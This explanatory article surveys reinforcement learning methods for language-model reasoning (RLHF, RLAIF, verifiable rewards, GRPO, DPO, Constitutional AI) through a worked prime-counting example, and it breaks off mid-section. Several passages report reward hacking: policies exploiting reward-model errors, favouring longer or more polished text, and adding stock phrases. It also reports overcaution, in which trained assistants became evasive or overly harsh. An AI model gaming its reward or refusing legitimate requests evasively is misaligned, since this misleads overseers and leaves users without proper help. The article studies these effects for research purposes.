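# Reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning: human and AI feedback, verifiable rewards, self-supervision and written feedback compared

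## What is being compared, and on which four points?

Large language models first learn by predicting the next word of existing text, a stage called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, describe reinforcement learning as the computationally dominant way to train a model for reasoning after pretraining. Reasoning here means the steps a model writes before giving its final answer.

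The scorer can be a person, a network trained on people's choices, another language model, an answer key, a program that runs the output, or a statistic computed from the model being trained. These scorers differ a lot in cost and in the range of tasks they can score, and researchers disagree about which of them need human labels.

### The training loop

A model might be given the prompt "How many prime numbers lie below 20?" The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, so the answer is 8. The model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, is a probability distribution over responses, so eight attempts give eight different responses. Each complete response, including its reasoning, is a rollout. Three rollouts might end in 8, four in 9 because they count 1 as a prime, and one in 7 because it misses a prime. The scorer gives each rollout a number, the reward, and an optimiser adjusts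 the policy's parameters. Besta and colleagues call these stages Generation, Assessment and Training. They then repeat with the adjusted policy.

The usual objective has two terms:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(q,o)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $q$ is a prompt, $o$ a rollout, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $R$ the reward. The first term is the average reward. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

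Sampling a response is not a smooth operation, and neither is checking an answer, so the optimiser cannot simply differentiate the reward. It uses the policy gradient instead:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]$$

The gradient on the right points towards parameters that make rollout $o$ more probable. The advantage $\hat{A}$ is the reward minus a baseline. The update makes the rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

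Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward to expect from each point in a response. PPO also limits each update by clipping. It compares a token's new probability with its probability under the policy that generated the response, and stops pushing the new probability further away once the ratio leaves a narrow band. *DAPO* (2025) gives the example of a token that starts at probability 0.01. With the usual band of 20%, PPO stops pushing that probability up once it passes 0.012.

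Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the critic. Its baseline is the average of the $G$ rollouts for the same prompt:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Each answer of 8 gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so in a rollout that ends in 9, the tokens that correctly list 11, 13 and 17 get the same −0.77 as the token that wrongly includes 1. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0, as DAPO does, leaves the advantages unchanged because the formula cancels both the offset and the scale.

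With this formula, every advantage is zero when all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, so the model learns nothing from the question. DAPO discards such questions and samples more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two biases in GRPO. First, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If only one rollout had reached 8, its advantage would be 2.65, about twice the present figure, although its distance from the mean would grow only from 0.625 to 0.875. Second, GRPO averages each rollout's loss over its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one, and wrong answers tend to get longer.

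### The penalty for drift

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence in the objective is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own rollouts. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference. PPO-based training on human preferences traditionally subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. Work on reasoning often puts the penalty in the loss instead, to avoid penalising long responses, as *ARMOR* (2026) explains.

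Liu and colleagues argue that the need for a penalty on moving away from the reference model depends on the reward. A learned reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy in that region. A rule that compares answers isn't limited to such a region, so they set $\beta$ to zero and save the memory that the reference model would take. DAPO also drops the penalty, on the ground that training on long reasoning moves the policy far from its starting point anyway. Liu and colleagues' argument depends on how accurate the rule is, since a policy can also drift towards answers that the rule marks incorrectly.

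Where developers do keep the penalty, the common implementation does not quite optimise the intended objective. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, testing two estimators of the divergence, each either in the reward or in the loss. Only the plain log-ratio in the reward gives an unbiased gradient, and it produced better models on mathematics and on science questions outside the training subject. GRPO's usual version, which puts the other estimator in the loss, trained stably but with a bias. Moving that estimator into the reward made training collapse.

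### Reward source and optimiser

The policy gradient formula does not depend on where the reward comes from. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, separate the reward source, which defines $R$, from the optimiser, which determines how advantages are estimated and how far the policy may move. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, likewise find that the main families of methods differ mostly in what the reward means and much less in algorithmic structure.

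In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) show the separation in practice by replacing GRPO's answer check with a measure of the model's own confidence and keeping the other settings identical. If we instead reward agreement with the most common answer on the primes question, the four rollouts that answered 9 each get +1 and the other four get −1. The same optimiser then trains the policy to count 1 as a prime.

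The two choices still interact, as the drift penalty shows, and together they affect how many large models training needs. Besta and colleagues describe a standard PPO setup with four: the policy, critic, reward model and reference. GRPO removes the critic, an answer check replaces the reward model, and setting $\beta$ to zero removes the reference, leaving only the policy.

In the DAPO experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition. Changes to clipping, sampling, loss averaging and the handling of over-long answers raised the score to 50%, with the same answer check throughout. When two papers use different rewards, the difference in their results may therefore come mostly from their optimisers.

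### Four points of comparison

Annotation need is how much human labelling the reward requires. Answers, preferences and grades count as labels, but prompts and pretraining text do not. There are three levels. At the first, every training example needs a label. At the second, people judge a fixed set of responses once, and a model trained on those judgements scores all later responses. At the third, the reward needs no labels during training. The human-feedback stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training after pretraining, is at the second level. It uses 75,815 prompts from an existing dataset and scores every rollout with an open reward model. This needs no new labels, although the reward model depends on earlier preference data.

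Environment dependence refers to what a method needs, besides the policy and any scoring model, before it can produce a reward. Some methods need nothing more. Others need an answer key, such as a stored 8 and a rule for comparing it with the rollout. The most dependent methods need something that runs or reacts, such as a sandbox that executes code, a proof checker, or a simulated website.

Domain scope is the set of tasks on which a higher reward goes with a better answer. Being able to compute a reward is not enough, since a confidence score is as easy to compute for a poem as for a sum. Yang and colleagues distinguish tasks with exact checks that are easy to run, tasks that allow partial checking, and fully open-ended tasks. They classify tasks by evaluation procedure, not by subject, and all three kinds occur within school mathematics. Counting the primes below 20 has an exact check,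 an informal proof that there are infinitely many primes allows partial checks, and explaining to a ten-year-old why 1 is not a prime is open-ended because the explanation has no single right form.

The last point, reward type, is easiest to see on a rollout that ends in 9:

- A binary reward is 0, because the answer is not 8.
- A graded reward might be 0.6, for sound work with one slip.
- A per-step reward scores each line, so the penalty can fall on the line that admits 1.
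- A probability-based reward comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, for instance how sharply the policy favours each next token.
- Written feedback is a sentence such as "1 is not a prime; remove it and recount."

In Pan and colleagues' formulation, an outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, while a step reward arrives at the end of each reasoning step. Different types of feedback also bring different statistical problems. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, the main difficulty with human preferences is estimating a hidden standard from noisy choices. An automatic check is usually much less noisy, but correct answers may be too rare for the policy to find.

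Written feedback counts as training here only if it changes the model's weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of feedback from feedback that repairs a single attempt.

### The usual labels

Six families cover most of the field. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores responses with a reward model, commonly fitted to pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has a language model supply the preferences or the scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in the strict sense that Besta and colleagues use, takes its reward from an automatic verifier and never from a learned reward model. Intrinsic rewards come from the policy's own probabilities or from agreement among its samples. A fifth family uses unlabelled text. In *Reinforcement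 Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the policy predicts the next sentence of a document, and a judge model compares the prediction with the real text. The sixth learns from written feedback, sometimes through self-distillation, in which the policy learns to match the predictions it makes when it can see the feedback.

The table gives the common description of each family. These descriptions are claims that still need to be tested against the evidence.

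| Family | Human annotation | Environment | Domain | Reward type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Heavy; reused through a reward model | None | Anything people can compare | Graded |
| RLAIF | Little or none | None | Anything a model can judge | Graded |
| RLVR | None | Answer key, tests or proof checker | Mathematics, code, other objective tasks | Binary |
| Intrinsic reward | None | None | Any prompt | Probability-based or agreement |
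| Unlabelled text | None | None beyond the text | Whatever the text covers | Binary match |
| Written feedback | Varies with who or what writes it | None to executable | Any task open to criticism | Written |

The RLVR row is disputed because sources disagree about whether the method needs human annotation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) lists needing no human annotation as one of RLVR's strengths. Li and colleagues say that RLHF and RLVR both rely on human annotation, and Zhao and colleagues point to the experts who write mathematical solutions and the test suites that code needs. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for running RLVR with fewer labels, is based on the premise that verified answers are costly.

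### Who wrote the answer?

Both sides are describing the same method. One counts the labour of scoring a rollout, the other the labour of preparing the question. Yang and colleagues offer a ladder that helps to keep these apart. It ranks sources of supervision by how much continuing human input they need:

- L0, per-instance human supervision: every training example comes with an answer, preference or judgement from a person.
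- L1, human-grounded evaluation: a reusable reward model, rubric or language-model judge carries people's criteria across many rollouts.
- L2, reward beyond human evaluation: the reward comes from model confidence, agreement among samples, an available reference or an observable outcome, while tasks and environments still come largely from outside.
- L3, experience beyond human design: the learning process also generates, selects or reorganises tasks and environments, within goals and limits that people set.
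- L4, autonomous co-evolution: rewards, tasks and policy adapt together, and people confine themselves to intent, safety constraints and independent oversight.

A pipeline can span several levels. In standard RLHF, the preference labels are at L0 and the reward model trained on them is at L1. Yang and colleagues also place RLVR with a human-written answer key at L0, because each new question needs a new answer even though the scoring is automatic.

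Moving from RLHF to RLVR can increase the number of labels needed for each additional question. An existing reward model can score a new prompt without any new label, as in Rufus-Air, whereas someone must add the new answer to an answer key. This complicates the familiar history in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (2025), which presents RLHF, RLVR and internal feedback as successive steps, each less reliant on external supervision.

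The ladder is also ambiguous, since "an available reference" counts as L2 while a reference answer supplied with each task counts as L0. Yang and colleagues settle such cases by asking how reusable the evidence is. The eight rollouts would receive the same rewards whether a teacher typed in the 8 or a short program listed the primes. But if "below 20" changed to "below 50", the teacher would have to supply a new answer, while the program could answer both questions and thousands more. With the program, the human contribution is the program itself.

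## How do human and AI judgements become a reward?

A program that lists the primes can score answers to thousands of questions because someone could write a rule for what makes an answer correct. Nobody can write such a rule for a clear explanation or a tactful reply, but people can usually say which of two replies they prefer. RLHF turns these choices into a reward. RLAIF works mostly the same way, except that a language model makes the choices.

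### From demonstrations to a reward model

The recipe that became standard comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues' *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They turned GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions instead of just continuing a text. OpenAI used a screening test to pick about 40 contractors, who supplied the human judgements.

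The contractors first wrote demonstrations, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was both the starting policy and the frozen reference. The contractors then ranked four to nine sampled responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that people tend to find comparing two responses much easier than writing an ideal one.

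The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of next-word probabilities. It learns from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that a person prefers response $o_w$ to response $o_l$ to the difference between their scores:

$$P(o_w \succ o_l \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,o_w) - r(q,o_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice. Suppose a labeller prefers a rollout that ends in 8 to one that ends in 9, and the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of that choice is about 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the labeller had chosen the 9, the loss would have been 1.17. The gradient pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which shrinks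 as the predicted probability of the labeller's choice rises.

Only the difference between scores matters, so 101.2 and 100.4 would fit this comparison equally well. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the demonstrations' scores averaged zero. This shift would be unnecessary with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score.

Comparisons also don't require either answer to be right. A labeller shown only the rollouts ending in 9 and 7 still has to prefer one. A reward model can therefore rank eight wrong answers, which gives GRPO a learning signal from a group where an answer check would give every rollout zero. That signal is useful if the higher-ranked wrong answers are better reasoned, but harmful if they are only better written.

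The comparisons from one ranking overlap, since each response appears in up to eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

### Optimising against the reward model

In the last stage the policy answers about 31,000 prompts that carry no labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scores the answers, and PPO updates the policy, with a KL penalty for drifting from the reference. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

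$$\pi^*(o\mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)\,\exp\!\big(r(q,o)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy reweights the reference probabilities by reward, more strongly when $\beta$ is small. If the two rollouts with scores 1.2 and 0.4 are equally likely under the reference, then with $\beta = 1$ the best policy favours the 8 by 2.2 to 1, the same odds that the reward model predicts for a labeller's choice. With $\beta = 0.1$ it favours the 8 by nearly 3,000 to 1. A weak penalty therefore turns a mild preference into near certainty, even when that preference comes from a mistake in the scores.

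Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving for the reward $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

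InstructGPT's labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred its 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Scores on some public language benchmarks fell during training, but mixing in ordinary pretraining updates reversed most of the drop.

None of this was aimed at reasoning. About 46% of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, and another 12% were open questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, still describes preference training as largely about style, and verifiable rewards as the main method for mathematics and code. However, preference reward models have improved mathematics scores in some experiments.

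### How much human judgement is in the data?

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model of that period therefore agreed with a person about as often as another person would, and it could not have done much better because the labellers often disagreed with one another.

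Preference datasets have since grown much larger. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained their main reward models on 26 million of them. The first stage covered about a million pairs. Annotators verified only some of the labels, and language models labelled other pairs using similar human-verified pairs as examples. In the second stage, language models and existing reward models filtered the remaining millions without human annotation.

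An ablation of one round of this pipeline suggests that the human part mattered most. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-verified pairs gave 0.9 points more than using them without that guidance. In a separate test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier open reward model, which was roughly nine times its size.

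RLHF can require less human annotation than usually described, because a small set of careful human judgements can guide the labelling of a much larger set of preference pairs. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how many judgements people made. It is still hard to do without that small set of human judgements.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used RLAIF to train an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm. Their criteria were 16 written principles, called the "constitution". Under one principle, the better response is the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

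The method begins with supervised learning. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. For example, it recommends an app when asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The developers then have the same model criticise its reply against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In the wifi example, the rewritten reply explains that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. The model makes up to four such revisions per prompt, and the developers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised replies. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals.

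In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the new model writes two replies to each prompt. A feedback model receives both as options in a multiple-choice question, together with one of the principles. The probabilities it gives to the two options become a soft label, such as 0.7 to 0.3. A reward model learns from these labels, and the rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, though. The people who supplied the older labels chose the more harmless reply, which was often evasive, so the assistant trained on those labels learned to evade. The evaluators in the new test had instructions to prefer replies that explained the objection.

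RLAIF still relied on substantial human annotation here, although it is commonly described as needing "little or no annotation". The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Human feedback had also trained the helpful assistant that wrote the first replies. People no longer labelled harm, but they wrote the principles.

### RLAIF against RLHF

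Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels directly. Using existing datasets of paired responses, they trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on choices made by PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. They then used each reward model to train a policy from PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model in the same family. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. None tested mathematics, code or multi-step reasoning.

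The researchers showed the AI labeller each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because models tend to favour one position. When the labeller wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its labels for summaries matched human preferences 78% of the time. People labelling the same kind of data agree with one another 73–77% of the time.

Human evaluators compared the trained policies with the supervised model from which both had started:

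| Test | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless replies | 88% | 76% |

Evaluators who compared the two policies directly chose the RLAIF summaries 50% of the time and the RLAIF dialogue 52% of the time. Neither rate differed significantly from an even split. The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time.

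The researchers estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The first figure uses OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, with the model reading each pair twice. The second uses Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words. Neither includes training annotators, paying experts or setting up the AI labelling. The prices are now three years old, but the reason for the gap should still hold, since a person's reading time costs more than a model's.

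These results seem to conflict with the Skywork ablation, in which unguided language models added almost nothing, but the two experiments measured different things. Lee and colleagues evaluated trained policies on tasks where style and coverage matter a lot, whereas the Skywork score averages reward-model tests that include factual and mathematical correctness. Lee and colleagues' reward model trained on AI labels matched held-out human choices about summaries 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels, but this gap didn't show up in the policies. Parity on summaries is therefore weak evidence that AI labels would match expert labels on proofs.

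### Scoring without a separate reward model

During training, the policy gradually moves away from the kinds of responses that the reward model scores accurately. Developers can collect new labels and train a new reward model, but this takes time. Lee and colleagues instead tried direct RLAIF, in which a language model scores every rollout during training.

The prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10. The score is not the single rating that the judge would write but the average over all ten, weighted by their probabilities:

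$$s(o\mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid q,o)$$

If the judge gives probability 0.3 to a rating of 7, 0.5 to 8 and 0.2 to 9, the score is 7.9. Two rollouts that would both receive an 8 can therefore get different rewards. The score is then rescaled to between −1 and 1. A developer can also put a rubric, a list of specific criteria, into the prompt.

On summaries, evaluators preferred direct RLAIF to the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a model trained using a reward model built from the same small judge's labels. When they compared the two methods directly, they preferred direct RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after adjustment for length. However, direct RLAIF requires the judge to score every rollout throughout training, whereas a labeller for a reward model labels each pair only once.

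For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still beat the starting one 66% of the time. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends self-judging over repeated rounds. In each round, the model writes several responses, judges them itself, and trains on the resulting preferences with DPO. Its judging improved along with its answers, so each round began with a better judge, although the gains probably level off in practice. The model can also repeat its own misjudgements in every round, since nothing outside it corrects them.

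### What happens when the policy trains too long

A score from a reward model or a judge is a proxy for whether people would like a response. A policy trained hard enough on that score finds responses that score well without being good. When Bai and colleagues overtrained their assistant, it became too harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, and it added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them.

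Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people rate responses throughout training would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then trained the policy on a proxy's scores and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

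The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The first formula is for reinforcement learning, and the second is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the response with the highest proxy score out of $n$. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is no longer the penalty strength. The first formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance, where the whole gain is lost. The researchers fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

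Simple noise can't explain the fall in the true reward. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true reward would keep rising, on average, half as much as the proxy. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must contribute. One candidate is that the policy starts producing kinds of text on which the proxy is systematically wrong.

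Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, and it did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds, the penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors but does not correct them.

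Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward. The policy is still learning from a limited set of comparisons.

How much would more comparisons help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. In their model the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward satisfies

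$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The intuition is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the labels give no information about the rest. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so even perfect use of the labels cannot gain more than that. The bound also implies that $K$, the limit on how far the policy can move, should grow roughly as $\log(pM)$, because a smaller limit leaves some of the labels' information unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

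Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model followed this pattern. As the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues used a model in place of human judges and reweighted or selected samples instead of training a policy, so the exact curve may differ in real RLHF. Still, adding more labels looks like an inefficient way to improve a reward model, which agrees with the Skywork finding that quality mattered more than quantity.

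### Length, style and position

The proxy's best-known error is favouring longer text. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, both trained policies wrote summaries averaging over 160 characters, against 132 for the starting model. Adjusting for length cut RLAIF's win rate from 71% to 59%, so much of the apparent improvement was associated with longer text. The evaluators were people, so the preference for length is not limited to models. The work on DPO found that adding a length correction to the objective did not fix overoptimisation, and that smaller models relied more on length.

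Reward models can also favour style over substance. RM-Bench tests them on pairs of responses, one better than the other, and varies how polished each looks. The better response has the more elaborate style in easy cases, and the worse one does in hard cases. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, one of the strongest open reward models before Skywork-Reward-V2, chose correctly in 92.1% of easy cases and 54.0% of hard ones. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters fell from 88.9% to 42.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model in Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 97.0% and 86.5%, which suggests that better data can remove much of this bias. The smallest model in that series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only 54.8% on hard cases.

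AI judges add biases of their own. Pan and colleagues list preferences for the judge's own writing and for a particular position in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the large PaLM 2 labeller chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. Averaging over both orders cancels the position bias for pairs but doesn't correct a judge's preference for its own style.

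### Checking long reasoning

For reasoning, the more serious limit is whether the evaluator can find the mistake. A labeller can see at a glance that a rollout has counted 1 as a prime, but if the same mistake is on page nine of a proof, they have to follow the first eight pages to find it. At the rate Lee and colleagues used, comparing two 3,000-word solutions would cost about $13, and a labeller who doesn't know the mathematics might still choose the wrong one. Yang and colleagues add that once tasks approach expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors at all.

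Annotators already get such help. The Skywork protocol required them to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgement. Liu and colleagues tested how much the tools contributed. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the task and on what a good answer needs raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol with tools raised it to 3.2. The three groups of labels covered different data, which alone could explain differences of up to 0.6 points, so the unaided labels may have added nothing. The test mixed many kinds of task and did not isolate long proofs, where unaided judgement should be weaker still.

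Pan and colleagues argue that RLHF is ill-suited to reasoning, because reasoning has to be consistent at every step and preferences tend to reward answers that merely read well. That seems right when people choose quickly, but less clearly so when the judge can work through the problem.

### Judges that reason, and judges that learn from known answers

A judge can write out its own reasoning before it gives a score. The best available evidence comes from JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs. Liu and colleagues give these accuracies, in per cent:

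| Judge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 50.6 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 62.3 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 59.1 | 78.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 63.0 | 74.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 67.5 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 76.6 | 80.0 |

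GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are ordinary chat models, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are trained to reason at length. The two o3-mini rows are the most informative because they show the same model with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning raised its accuracy on reasoning pairs from 69.4% to 89.8%, but on knowledge pairs only from 63.0% to 67.5%. Thinking longer helps a judge check a derivation but does much less to supply a fact it never learned. The Skywork model, which outputs a score with no written reasoning, did best on knowledge and mathematics.

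Writing out reasoning does not guarantee accurate judgements. J1-Llama-70B, a judge designed to reason, scored 60.0% on the same benchmark, level with GPT-4o. Reasoning can also make a judge overconfident. Bai and colleagues found that once their feedback model had written reasoning in favour of one option, it gave that option a probability near 100%. They got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

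All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Today's judges are very likely better, but the policies they judge have improved too. Accuracy on fixed pairs is an imperfect guide to how well a judge works as a reward, because training favours responses that the judge wrongly rates highly. A judge with 86% accuracy gets about one pair in seven wrong, and the policy can learn to exploit any pattern in those errors. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the reward model that agreed less often with human choices (74.2% against 77.9%) produced the better summariser.

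Developers can also train the judge on cases where the right verdict is known. For the primes question, whose stored answer is 8, a developer pairs a rollout that ends in 8 with one that ends in 9 and rewards the judge for choosing the first. No person needs to read either rollout, and after training on many such pairs, the judge can score questions that have no stored answer. Liu and colleagues point to concurrent work in which reward models kept improving with more data on objective preferences but not on subjective ones, as one would expect if known answers make cleaner labels.

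It is unclear how far the skill carries over to other tasks. On questions with short answers, a judge can succeed by solving the problem itself and comparing final answers, which helps little with a proof or an essay. This approach also requires known answers, and a developer who has them can use them to reward the policy directly.

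## How do checkable answers train reasoning, and what must people still supply?

When a question has a stored answer, a short program can check the policy's answer and assign the reward, without a judge or reward model. This is the simplest form of RLVR. Nobody has to read the rollouts, but people still supply the questions and answers. How many are needed depends heavily on what the model can already do.

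### From the final answer to the update

The program first has to find the answer in the response. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, describes the usual arrangement: the model puts its final answer in a marked place, such as a box in mathematical typesetting, and a simple text pattern picks it out. If $a$ is the stored answer, the reward is

$$R(q,o)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{extract}(o)=a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

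On the primes question, the extracted answer is 8, the correct one, in three of the eight rollouts. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of about +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.77. If six of the next eight rollouts are correct, the advantages become +0.58 and −1.73. As the policy improves, the advantage for each correct rollout shrinks and the penalty for each wrong one grows. Once all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the update vanishes.

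The reward does not depend on how the rollout reached its answer. A rollout that lists 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 wrongly includes 1 and omits 19, but it still counts eight numbers and gets +1.29. Sound reasoning should reach the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, so training favours sound reasoning on average, but not on every question.

Many different programs can solve the same task, so the checker runs the code on test cases instead of comparing its text with a reference answer. Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the primes below $n$, and the tests expect 8 for 20, 15 for 50 and 0 for 2. A function that mistakenly includes $n$ itself passes the first two tests, because 20 and 50 are not primes, but returns 1 on the third. It scores 0 under the common all-or-nothing rule and two thirds under partial credit, but without the third test it would get full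 marks under both.

### From DeepSeekMath to R1-Zero

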